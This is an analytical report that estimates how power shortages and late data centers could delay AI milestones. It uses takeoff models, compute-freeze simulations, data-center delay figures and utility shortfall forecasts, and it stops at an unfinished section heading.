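The simple calculation has effective compute growing about 3.2-fold a year. The full model adds bottlenecks that slow this growth, and help from AI then cuts the 12 years to 5. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI able to do 20% of the tasks in AI research would speed it up 1.3-fold, and AI able to do 40% would speed it up 1.8-fold. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change his inputs and run the model.

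In Davidson's model, a compute shortage leaves less compute for training and experiments. It also limits how many copies of an AI can run, and Davidson counts a task as automated only when there are enough copies to replace everyone who does it.

Losing 20% of training compute would by itself cause only a short delay. On a logarithmic scale, that loss is about a fortieth of a 10,000-fold increase. If effective compute grew at a steady exponential rate, the loss would add about 3.5 months to the 12 years, or 1.5 months to the 5. Most of any larger delay would have to come from slower research.

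### How the AI Futures Model uses compute

The AI Futures Model has a similar structure but replaces one of the least certain inputs, the training requirement, which Cotra and Davidson estimated partly from comparisons with the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead extrapolates METR's time horizons up to the length its developers think an automated coder would need. It also reports that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected.

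In the model, a developer divides its compute in fixed shares among training, experiments and running AI coders. The number of useful experiments it can complete depends on its experiment compute and its coding labor, both human and AI. Total research effort is that number multiplied by the researchers' "taste", their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort improves the algorithms according to the same kind of equation that Whitfill and his co-authors use. Better algorithms and more training compute then produce AI that codes better and eventually has better taste.

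A shortage weakens every part of this loop except the human staff. Experiment compute becomes more important as AI takes over the coding, because the supply of chips is then the main limit on experiments and extra coding labor adds little. At the developers' usual settings, unlimited coding labor with the same compute would increase research effort at most 15-fold. They are very unsure of this limit, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201.

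The developers' previous model, from April 2025, included only labor as an input to research. Adding experiment compute delayed their median date for superhuman coding by about a year. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff delayed it by about another year.

The fixed shares are a weakness when the model is used to study shortages. A real company would at least cut its least useful work first, so fixed shares probably make a shortage look somewhat worse than it would be. When a reader asked why the developers hadn't assumed that companies divide their compute in the best possible way, the developers answered that they had other priorities and that it is unclear what "best" means here. If a company only wanted the best possible model at the end of the year, it should spend all its compute on experiments and then switch entirely to training at some point, which seems unrealistic.

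### Freezing compute in 2027 or 2029

One of the model's developers simulated what would happen if compute for experiments and training stopped growing, using Daniel Kokotajlo's preferred parameter values. The runs cover the automated coder and a later milestone, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Growth of compute | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
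| --- | --- | --- |
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

A freeze in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, while a freeze in 2029 delays it by only one. The developer keeps its existing chips and loses only the ones it would have added, so the loss starts at zero and grows over time. If compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, a developer that stopped adding chips at the start of 2027 would have about a nineteenth of its planned compute by March 2030, around when the automated coder would normally have arrived, and one that stopped in 2029 would have a third.

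Less work also remains when the freeze starts later. At the start of 2029, the automated coder is about 1.2 years away at the normal pace and 2.2 years away with frozen compute. At the start of 2027, it is more than three years away at the normal pace, and a freeze makes the wait about four times as long.

The late freeze has a much larger effect on the step from the automated coder to superintelligence, which takes three times as long because by then the freeze has lasted for years and AI research depends heavily on experiment compute. The developer who ran the test thinks this is a slight underestimate, since the model leaves out AI's help in designing better chips.

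The nine-year delay depends on the automated coder arriving in 2030 if there is no freeze. Kokotajlo's more recent median, from the AI Futures Project's early 2026 update, is mid-2028, only 18 months after a freeze at the start of 2027. For that date, interpolating between the two runs gives a delay of one to two years.

A power shortfall would also be milder than a freeze, because operators could still replace old chips with more efficient ones. The runs are more useful for showing how the delay depends on timing than for estimating its length.

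### Ten times the compute, 2.5 times the research

The fourfold slowdown after the 2027 freeze follows from a few simpler estimates. From interviews and surveys, the developers estimate that ten times the experiment compute would increase research effort about 2.5-fold. This means effort grows with compute to the power of 0.4, so doubling compute would increase effort by about 32%.

Labor has a weaker effect than compute. A hundred times as many people writing code would only double research effort, though the developer rounded this estimate up to threefold to allow for other kinds of research labor. At the time of the runs, experiment compute was growing about threefold a year and staff about twofold, and the developer expected these rates to fall to about twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030. At these rates, compute growth increases research effort by 30–55% a year and staff growth increases it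 by 10–20%, so compute accounts for about 70% of the total increase.

A freeze therefore leaves research effort growing at 30% of its normal rate. Algorithmic progress slows gradually toward 30% of its normal speed, and averages about half its normal speed over the 12 years to 2039. Growth in training compute, which would have provided roughly half of total progress, stops completely, so total progress averages about a quarter of its normal speed.

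The full model combines compute and labor in a single equation:

X = (α × (E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is the number of useful experiments, E is experiment compute, L is coding labor, and α is the weight on compute. The powers of 0.65 and 0.5 give each input diminishing returns. The developers' median for ρ is −0.155. A negative ρ means neither input can fully replace the other.

The 2.5-fold estimate can be checked against this equation. Setting today's E and L to 1 and choosing α so that unlimited labor gives the 15-fold maximum makes α about 0.66. Ten times the compute then gives 2.6 times as many experiments, and a hundred times the labor gives 2.0 times as many, both close to the developers' figures.

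The estimates match, but that doesn't show they are correct. The developers seem to have chosen the values in the equation to fit researchers' answers to questions like these. They write that only some of the model's parameters have data behind them and that the rest are "intuitive guesses." Researchers may have little basis for their answers either, since few have worked at a company whose compute suddenly changed tenfold. A better test would compare how fast a company's algorithms improved before and after a large change in its compute.

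In the equation, compute also becomes more important when AI coding labor is abundant. The labor term almost disappears, and research effort depends on compute to the power of 0.65 instead of 0.4. Losing 20% of experiment compute would then reduce research effort by about 13.5%, compared with about 9% today. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses an intermediate power of 0.5.

### A tenfold cut

In 2026 the model's developers studied a different kind of loss, in which a company reaches a milestone and then suddenly and permanently loses 90% of its research compute. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and training. The company takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone as it would if its compute had stayed at the level before the cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

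The developers had to change the model first, because the usual formula for effective compute, A × C, doesn't handle a sudden cut well. A is the quality of the algorithms, and C is all the training compute the company has used so far. Treating the cut as a tenfold fall in C exaggerates the slowdown, because it makes the company's best AI model much worse overnight, although in reality the company still has it. Treating the cut as slower growth in C makes it look too mild, with progress slowing by about half or less, because each new algorithm still improves the result of all past training, as if the company had redone its old training runs without using more compute.

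In the changed model, better algorithms improve only the training that comes after them:

yearly increase in effective compute = A × T

where T is the training compute the company uses per year. This treats all training as one continuous run. Real companies sometimes start again from scratch, for example with a new architecture, and that would take far longer with a tenth of the chips. A real cut might therefore slow progress somewhat more than the model suggests.

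Comparing the company with and without the cut, at the same level of effective compute, gives the size of the slowdown. Suppose the cut divides compute by k and makes progress N times slower in the long run. Effective compute grows at a rate proportional to A × T, and the cut makes T k times smaller. For progress to be only N times slower, the algorithms must be k ÷ N times better than they would be without the cut. This is possible because the company with less compute took longer to reach the same level of effective compute and spent that time improving its algorithms.

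Those better algorithms are harder to improve further. In the equation from the previous section, λ is the exponent on experiment compute and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Having k times less compute slows algorithmic progress by a factor of k^λ, and having better algorithms slows it by another (k ÷ N)^β. When training compute is constant, effective compute can't keep growing faster than the algorithms improve, so the two factors together must equal N:

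N = k^λ × (k ÷ N)^β

Solving for N gives

N = k^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β))

If ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), only the loss of research effort would matter, and with λ at 0.65, a tenfold compute cut would slow progress 4.5-fold. If ideas got harder to find extremely quickly, better algorithms could hardly make up for the missing training compute, and progress would slow tenfold.

The developers' post on the model seems to put β at about 0.315 in the median case. With λ at 0.65, the formula gives a 5.4-fold slowdown. In the simulations with median parameters, the slowdown ranged from 5.2-fold to about 6-fold, depending on when the cut came, so the formula is a good approximation.

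The formula applies only some time after the cut. At first, training compute has fallen but the algorithms haven't changed, so progress slows by the full factor of ten. It then recovers gradually as the algorithms improve relative to the company's existing AI model. A brief shortage could therefore slow progress more, while it lasts, than the long-run figure implies.

Most of the uncertainty about N comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving today. The other main source is how research effort responds to experiment compute, an estimate that again comes from polling AI researchers. The 80% interval therefore reflects the developers' uncertainty about their inputs, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

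### Smaller cuts

A power shortfall would probably reduce a large US developer's compute by much less than 90%. The table applies the formula to smaller cuts, using the exponents that reproduce the median and the ends of the 80% interval for a tenfold cut. Each value is the developer's time from one milestone to the next with the cut, divided by the time without it.

| Research compute lost | Low end | Median | High end |
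| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 33% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.87 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |

With 20% less compute, progress that would have taken a year takes about 14.3 months. The estimated delay is slightly shorter if the cut comes well before AI automates research. Two years before the automated coder, a tenfold cut slows progress about fivefold. At that rate, a 20% cut would slow progress by a factor of 1.17, so a year's progress would take about 14 months.

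The formula assumes that λ stays the same throughout the cut, which is reasonable when compute changes by a fifth but doubtful when it changes tenfold. It also assumes that the cut falls equally on all research compute. The slowdown would be different if a developer protected its training runs or took chips from customers.

A more important limitation is that both versions of the company have stopped adding chips. The table compares fixed amounts of compute rather than a shortage with normal progress, so its values can't replace the earlier delay formula for a developer that keeps expanding.

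In the earlier example of a lasting gap, a developer's compute quadruples every year but stays 20% below plan, which keeps the developer 1.9 months behind in compute. If its staff grows as planned and it divides its compute in the same way, its research can't fall more than 1.9 months behind either. This is true however much AI speeds up research, as long as more compute never makes research slower. If compute doubles every year instead, the maximum delay is 3.9 months.

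A 20% compute gap can delay a developer by a couple of months in total if compute keeps growing. If growth stops, the developer never gets the missing compute, so the delay has no maximum and increases by 2.3 months for every year of progress the developer would otherwise have made.

### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

The models differ on how much AI could progress if compute stopped growing. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions, growth in time horizons would eventually fall toward zero. In the AI Futures Model, AI labor and taste keep improving for a while, so the automated coder still arrives if compute is frozen, though possibly years late.

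Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which Davidson co-wrote, is more optimistic about progress without new chips. Its model holds compute fixed and starts when AI has fully automated AI research. Progress then depends mainly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. Davidson and his co-author put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

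Acceleration is less likely in the AI Futures Model. One case assumes that only AI's research taste improves, with no extra compute or coding labor. With median parameters, each doubling of AI's contribution to research then takes 20% longer than the last, but the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. That 38% and the earlier, higher percentage measure somewhat different things, but under both, progress could plausibly speed up or stall.

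In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calls the need for large experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Model's developers, thinks companies with vast amounts of AI labor could shift to research that needs fewer experiments. The model leaves out this shift, so it may overstate the effect of a compute shortage after AI has automated most research.

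For a modest power shortfall, the disagreement mainly affects how long the steps after the automated coder take. If AI could get to superintelligence in a year on a fixed stock of chips, a 20% smaller stock would add about 2.3 months. If it would take five years, the same shortage would add almost a year, although by then the developer would probably have found more power.

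## What late data centers have cost so far

Data centers have been opening late since at least 2025, partly because of power shortages. If these shortages delay AI as the models predict, the effect should already have begun, though it may still be too small to see.

### How much capacity was late

Worldwide, 26% of the data center capacity due in 2025 was delayed, and only 5 of the 16 GW due in 2026 was under construction early that year, according to the market research firm Sightline Climate (2026). *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America*, an article by the infrastructure investor Stonepeak, uses these often-cited global figures as evidence of an American problem.

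Wang (2026) explains the data behind these figures in *Data center outlook*. Sightline tracks 777 sites of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, totaling 190 GW. About 140 of them were due to open in 2026. In February, 11 GW of the 16 GW due that year had no visible construction. Sites typically take 12–18 months to build, so Wang expected 30–50% of the year's capacity to be late. She also found that developers had quietly moved the opening dates of another 10% of projects due in 2025. It isn't clear whether the 26% is a share of capacity, as she writes, or of the 110 projects due in 2025, as Latitude Media reports. Smaller and newer developers had the most delays, so if the 26% is a share of projects, it probably overstates the lost capacity.

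A record of nearly 6 GW of data center capacity opened in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If that was 64–74% of what developers had planned, 2 to 3 GW was late. The world's AI data centers had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of the year, so the late sites would have added 7–11%. The world's AI compute was growing 2.6-fold a year, so the setback was about one month.

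This estimate may be too low, because Sightline's list leaves out small sites and those announced before 2024. The world's AI capacity probably grew by about 15 GW in 2025, since compute grew 2.6-fold and chips became about a third more efficient. If all the new capacity ran late as often as Sightline's sites, the setback was two to three months. Both estimates include delays from every cause, not only power.

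News outlets soon turned the forecast for 2026 into a claim that developers had delayed or canceled half of the year's US data centers. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject that claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast. They say satellite images show that the two largest cloud companies alone are building more than the 5 GW that Sightline counted. They also think Sightline's list includes many projects that nobody should have expected in 2026. The developer of Data City, for example, promised 300 MW for that year, but satellite images show no physical progress. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for sites that the cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

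They are probably right about cancellations, since Sightline itself had counted only nine. The disagreement about delays is partly about what to compare the opening dates with. A forecaster who allows for long waits for grid connections will see few data centers open later than expected, but the waits still delay them compared with data centers in a country that has plenty of power.

Other counts are close to Sightline's and may have the same weakness. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) presents a study funded by the financial firm Marex. The study's researchers think a significant share of announced capacity is inflated or postponed. Tom's Hardware reports that an analytics group saw possible delays at 40% of AI construction sites. Oracle, which builds sites for OpenAI, denies that any of its OpenAI sites are late.

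### Power and the other causes

None of these counts separates power from other causes of delay. Knuhtsen and his co-authors describe three late projects in detail, and power was the main cause of only one. The chip rental company Nebius planned to have 100 megawatts running in New Jersey by the end of 2025. It had about 25 megawatts in mid-December because suppliers delivered equipment late and installing the cooling took longer than putting up the building. Core Scientific missed its target of 250 megawatts by the end of 2025 because of permit problems, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips.

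The third project is OpenAI's planned site in New Mexico, where Oracle tried to avoid the grid by proposing two gas plants on the site. It asked for a limit on each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. The state calculated that the plants could emit 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells instead. Fuel cells pollute much less but still need gas from a pipeline that hasn't been built. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal energy regulator began a full review. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the site to first have power in 2029.

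The site is to have 1.75 GW of IT power. If all of it had been due by the end of 2027, losing it would leave OpenAI with about 15% less than the 12 GW that Epoch AI uses as an example for that year. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, that would set OpenAI back by about 1.6 months, unless it found chips elsewhere. The case also suggests a weakness in Morgan Stanley's estimate that fuel cells have a 90% chance of success, because the cells can arrive on time and still have no gas to run on.

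Microsoft seems to have lost sales for lack of power. Stonepeak reports that the company has an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders it can't fill because of power constraints. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a press article copied on neonvagabond.xyz, reports that Microsoft built 2 GW of data centers in a year but its executives still told investors they had turned customers away. Both accounts are secondhand, and a lack of "power capacity" can also mean a lack of finished buildings. The backlog is hard to convert into gigawatts because cloud contracts often run for several years. It does suggest that the shortage partly affected cloud customers, who may have wanted the chips for work that had little to do with frontier research.

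In a survey by Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells, data center companies often expected power one to two years earlier than utilities thought they could provide it (Data Center Frontier, *The Gigawatt Bottleneck*, 2026). A developer that ordered chips to arrive when it expected power, and had no other source of power, would lose those one to two years at the site.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Texas utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process. No project in that process can proceed until the audit is complete, and the state must refuse to connect any project that doesn't comply, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). Developers must disclose their electricity and water demand, on-site generation,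 public subsidies and owners.

The order does not ban construction. It does not automatically affect existing sites, and projects on other grids follow a separate process (Bavto, 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*). But ERCOT stopped its first group review of large connection requests. Developers had expected to learn by 7 August how ERCOT would classify their projects, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which calls the delay indeterminate.

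Requests in ERCOT's queue came to 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of that was for data centers, about three times the 143.5 GW that Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports for data centers in October 2025. Most of the requested demand will never exist. In April, when the queue was over 410 GW, SemiAnalysis classed 311 GW of it as phantom demand.

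The number of projects better measures what the state stopped. ERCOT told the regulator that 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, would go through the audit, and state officials expected the audit to take several months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*. Most of those projects would therefore wait until about the end of 2026 or later.

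The pause can hardly have reduced computing in 2026, because a site still waiting for approval in August would usually need more than a year of construction. It could matter in 2028, when Texas is expected to have nearly 30% of US data center capacity, according to Bloom's survey. If the audit made all that capacity four months late while other states kept to their schedules, it would delay US capacity as a whole by about a month. The actual effect should be smaller, since many sites due by then already have approval. Removing phantom projects could also speed up reviews of the rest.

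### Planned and actual dates at the largest sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when the largest US sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those forecasts with later estimates. The dates for Colossus 2 and Abilene assume that facility power is 1.4 times IT power.

| Site and main user | Power source | 1 GW expected | 1 GW reached | Late by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
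| New Carlisle, Anthropic | Grid | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, xAI | Gas turbines nearby | February 2026 | April–June 2026 | 2–4 months |
| Prometheus, Meta | Grid and on-site | May 2026 | Not by November 2026 | 6 months or more |
| Abilene, OpenAI | Grid and on-site | July 2026 | About November 2026 | 4 months |

These dates are only accurate to within a few months. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Prometheus, at an estimated 0.8–0.95 GW, may already have passed 1 GW. The forecasts were also only months old, so a site already behind its original plan could look almost on time.

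On-site generation made the most difference at xAI's first Colossus site, which took 122 days to build. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 5,000 of its 100,000 H100s. Works in Progress reports that xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines and ran the site partly off-grid for months. Without the turbines, nearly all of the chips could not have run until the grid upgrade.

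xAI repeated the method at Colossus 2, with turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the site had 239 megawatts of IT power by October. Elon Musk claimed in January 2026 that it had reached 1 GW, but Epoch found cooling for only about 350 megawatts, 3DTested reports. Cooling was therefore a limit at that point, whether or not there was enough electricity. The site reached an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power in June, less than 16 months after work began.

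At Abilene, power probably wasn't the main cause of the delay. The developer, Crusoe, finished the first building about a year after its walls started going up. Building permits scheduled the third and fourth for March 2026, but they were not yet online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts their opening slightly earlier, in late May. By March the site had a 200-megawatt substation and an apparently finished gas plant with a permitted capacity of 360 megawatts. Together these could supply 560 megawatts, close to the roughly 577 that four buildings need at most. A larger substation looked complete in July, when workers were still fitting out the last four buildings.

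But satellite images can't show whether the equipment worked. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that the site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling. In September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch extrapolated its November date for the last two from the pace of earlier ones.

Abilene's on-site plant was also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants but not chips, compared with the usual $9–11 billion. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which began at around the same time, used the grid and reached 1 GW first. Amazon had found a place with a large connection available, so this doesn't show that the grid is generally faster. But it does suggest that on-site generation is worth its cost mainly where the alternative is a long wait for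 a grid connection.

Epoch AI still expects the first phase of Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to open in January 2028, as it did in November 2025. Epoch's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) lists new grid stations for a 1.8 GW load as due in December 2026, 13 months before the computers. On those dates, the buildings rather than power limit when the site can open. But the opening date comes from a Meta blog post, and Epoch assumes that three gas turbines will be finished at about the same time and serve only as backup. If the site needs them for normal operation, power could determine the opening date.

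### Whether capabilities slowed

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 to 15 points a year through September 2026, with no slowdown. METR's more recent assessment of Anthropic suggests faster progress, at least at that company.

A delay of one to three months would be hard to see in the index. The best score rises by 14 to 15 points a year, so the delay would lower it on a given date by about 1 to 4 points. The score rises only when a developer releases a better model, and major releases are often months apart, so a delay of this size would look much like an ordinary gap between releases. For comparison, some developers paused part of their training for weeks in 2026 for safety reasons, about as long as the lower estimate of the 2025 setback.

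The index also ends too early to test most of the delays in the table. A site that should have opened in March 2026 would have needed time to run experiments, then about 100 days for a large training run, before it affected a released model. Scores up to September 2026 therefore mainly reflect delays from 2025 or earlier.

A steady trend doesn't rule out a loss from late data centers, because nobody knows how fast the index would have risen with enough power. If AI was speeding up research, as METR's team thinks it was at Anthropic, that could have partly offset the slowdown from late sites and left the trend looking normal.

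Developers can also protect their best models by moving compute from other uses or renting it from competitors, as Anthropic did with xAI's Colossus 1. The index can keep rising at the same rate even when a developer with late data centers falls behind, because it tracks the best model from any developer.

The steady trend is still evidence against a very long delay. If late power had set progress back six months every year, the index would have risen nearly 30 points a year without the shortage, twice as fast as it did. For the trend to stay steady, something else would have had to speed up progress a lot just as the shortage slowed it. A delay of a month or two would not require that coincidence.

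Comparing developers would be a better test than tracking the best score. OpenAI's main site was about four months late and Anthropic's about two, so OpenAI's models should have fallen slightly behind where they would otherwise have been. But the companies also differ in algorithms, staff and the compute they rent elsewhere, and any of these could easily outweigh a two-month difference in delay. Comparing how many experiments each company ran before and after a site opened late would be more useful, but only the companies can do that.

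## Three shortfalls carried through to dates

In November 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast 69 GW of new demand through 2028, with a gross shortfall of 44 GW and a net shortfall of 13 GW. A few assumptions convert each shortfall into a delay for AI. A third, much harsher case is a halt, in which US data centers get no new power from the start of 2027 and compute grows only because operators replace old chips with better ones.

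### The net and gross shortfalls

The table takes a milestone that AI would otherwise reach on 1 January 2029, when the whole shortfall has built up.

| Step | Assumption | Net shortfall (13 GW) | Gross shortfall (44 GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New power by the end of 2028 | The bank's demand forecast of 69 GW is right | 56 GW | 25 GW |
| Chips without power | Each gigawatt would run 1 million H100-equivalents | 13 million | 44 million |
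| A developer's compute | Everyone loses the same share | 10–19% below plan | 33–64% below plan |
| Research compute | Developers keep the same split between research and customers | 10–19% below plan | 33–64% below plan |
| Delay in compute | Compute grows 2.2-fold a year | 1.6–3.2 months | 6–15 months |
| Milestone | It depends only on research compute | February–April 2029 | July 2029–April 2030 |

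These are illustrations more than predictions, because they count all data centers and let nobody move compute to more important work.

The upper end of each range comes from new capacity alone. The 69 GW that developers planned is 1.23 times the 56 GW outcome and 2.76 times the 25 GW outcome. The lower end adds the 64.4 GW that S&P Global reports for existing US data centers to both the plan and the outcome, which reduces these ratios to 1.11 and 1.49. The two sources overlap slightly, because the bank's 69 GW includes 2025 and S&P's total already contains about 13 GW added that year. Removing the overlap raises the lower ends only to 1.7 and 7 months.

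For AI, the delay is probably closer to the upper end. Many existing sites have no AI chips, and the AI chips already installed do less computation per watt than new ones. If the US had about 20 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, adding that instead of the 64.4 GW gives delays of 2.4 and 10 months.

The growth rate of 2.2-fold a year is too low for OpenAI, but it fits the country as a whole. Meeting the June 2026 demand forecast that Waggs describes, 67.6 GW over three years, would raise US AI capacity from about 20 GW to 88 GW, or 1.64-fold a year. Chips also become 26–40% more efficient each year, so compute would grow 2.1- to 2.3-fold a year. For a developer whose compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the net shortfall means a delay of one to two months, and the gross shortfall means a delay of four to ten.

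Newer versions of the bank's forecast mostly fall within these ranges. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a gross shortfall of 38 GW, which would mean a delay of 5–12 months when measured against the June demand forecast. The October forecast put demand at 116 GW. Its net shortfall of 43 GW would mean a delay of 4–7 months, and its gross shortfall of 70 GW would mean 7–14 months. The net shortfall has therefore become more serious since 2025, while the gross shortfall would cause about the same delay as before.

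S&P's forecast makes the original net shortfall look less like a shortage. S&P expects data centers to need 183.2 GW of grid power in 2030, which implies about 121 GW at the end of 2028 if demand grows steadily from 64.4 GW. Under the net shortfall, data centers would have 120 GW, which is less than Morgan Stanley's forecast of demand but about equal to S&P's forecast of grid demand. S&P leaves out on-site generation, so its figure for total demand would be somewhat higher.

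### Protecting research

Developers would not cut every use of compute equally. Suppose a developer plans to give 60% of its compute to research and 40% to customers, a split between OpenAI's in 2025 and Anthropic's in early 2026. Under the net shortfall, it can keep research at the planned level by cutting its service to customers by 24–47%. Its research milestones then arrive on time, but it loses revenue.

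The gross shortfall is much harder to absorb. If existing sites count, the developer has to cut service to customers by 82%. If only new capacity counts, its whole fleet is smaller than the share it had planned for research, so it would have 40% too little research compute even if it served no customers. Serving none would still cut the delay from 15 months to just under 8, but few companies could pay for their chips without customers.

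A developer could also take compute from other firms. Counting new capacity alone, a developer with 20% of US AI compute would need to raise its share to about 25% to make up for the net shortfall, or to 55% for the gross shortfall. Reaching 25% seems feasible for a company with enough money, but reaching 55% would require most other US AI companies to shrink drastically.

In both cases developers would still have enough power for their largest training run, so the delay would mainly affect later models.

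### A tighter limit on chips or money

The forecast of 69 GW assumes that manufacturers deliver all the chips. If a memory shortage held deliveries to 55 GW, the 56 GW of power available under the net shortfall would be enough to run them all, so that shortfall would cause no delay. AI would still be late compared with the bank's forecast, but memory would be the cause. Under the gross shortfall, only 25 GW of the 55 GW of chips could run, so on new capacity alone the delay would fall from 15 months to 12. A chip shortage therefore has to be severe before a large power shortfall stops causing a delay.

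A lack of money would have the same effect. Aigazine, a minor outlet, reports that Morgan Stanley puts the cost of filling the gap at roughly $60 billion per gigawatt, or $2.6 trillion for 44 GW. Aigazine presents this as the cost of generation and grid equipment, but it almost certainly includes the data centers and their chips, since a gas plant costs about $1–2.5 billion per gigawatt.

### No new power from 2027

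In the third case, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, or 1.26- to 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. Whitfill and colleagues expect growth in time horizons to slow in proportion, so each milestone would take 2.3 to 3.4 times as long to reach. A milestone otherwise one year away would be 16–29 months late, and one otherwise ten years away would be 13–24 years late.

The estimate for the near milestone is too high, because the proportional rule skips the gradual transition to slower growth. Whitfill and his co-authors' equation for algorithmic progress can include it. If λ is 1 and λ ÷ β is 0.95, the new wait t solves

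x × t + 0.95 × ln(1 + (G ÷ x) × (e^(x × t) − 1)) = 1.95 × G × T

Here T is the wait at the normal pace, G is ln 2.2, and x is the logarithm of the slower growth rate, either ln 1.26 or ln 1.4. The first term on the left is the growth in training compute, and the second is the improvement in algorithms. The right side is the total growth in effective compute required to reach the milestone.

| Date at the normal pace | Date with no new power | Delay |
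| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2027 | October–November 2027 | 3–5 months |
| January 2028 | September 2028–January 2029 | 8–13 months |
| January 2030 | November 2032–November 2034 | 3–5 years |
| January 2037 | 2049–2058 | 12–22 years |

Faster normal growth lengthens the delay from the halt, because a developer that was growing quickly loses more when it can no longer add power. If compute would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year, the halt would delay the milestone one year away by 16–22 months and the one ten years away by 24–38 years. Faster normal growth shortens the delay from the other two shortfalls.

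### Why distant milestones slip by years

A halt delays later milestones more than near ones because it removes only future additions. A year after it begins, developers still have about 60% of the compute they had planned, so most of what the near milestone needs is available.

After ten years, planned compute would have grown about 2,700-fold, while actual compute would have grown 10- to 29-fold. Developers would then have at most about 1% of their planned compute.

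By contrast, the net and gross shortfalls each delay every later milestone by a fixed number of months if the missing share stays the same. A shortage therefore causes delays of years only if it keeps lowering the growth rate for much of the wait.

A complete halt probably wouldn't last that long. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* projects that the power crunch will be most severe through 2028 and 2029 and that supply will then begin to catch up. Buyers ordered 18 GW of gas turbines for the US in the first half of 2025, and much of that capacity will start running in the late 2020s and early 2030s. If power stopped growing for three years and compute then returned to 2.2-fold growth, developers would stay 1.7 to 2.1 years behind. The milestone due in 2037 would arrive around 2039 instead of in the 2050s.

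### Comparison with the freeze runs

In the AI Futures Model's freeze runs, the automated coder arrived one year late if it had been 1.2 years away, and about nine years late if it had been just over three years away. The formula gives delays of 10–16 months and 3–5 years for a halt in new power at roughly the same distances. The freeze should cause a longer delay because it also rules out replacing old chips.

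But the close match for the near milestone is partly a coincidence, because the two models give very different results when compute stops growing. With no growth, the formula gives a wait of about 160 years for a milestone that would otherwise be three years away. The AI Futures Model gives 12 years, because it also counts the work of human staff and AI. This suggests that the proportional rule becomes unreliable when compute grows slowly. The delays of 12–22 years in the table are therefore probably too long, even if the halt lasted for decades.

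### Published forecasts of the delay

Nobody seems to have published a forecast that converts a power shortage directly into a delay in AI capabilities. The closest is Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, which is based on OpenAI's spending plans and doesn't isolate the effect of power. They also released a web app that converts any projection of future compute into a projection of time horizons, which a power forecaster could use to make such an estimate.

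Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* includes power plants among its causes of delay, but it doesn't give a date for when AI would reach any particular capability.

Some timeline forecasts already include slower compute growth. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares actual progress with AI 2027, the authors' scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before allowing for AI's help with research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected this step to take longer because training compute and staff would grow more slowly. If they expected power shortages to cause part of this slowdown, adding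 a separate delay for power would count the same loss twice.

### Are the delays larger than the disagreement among forecasters?

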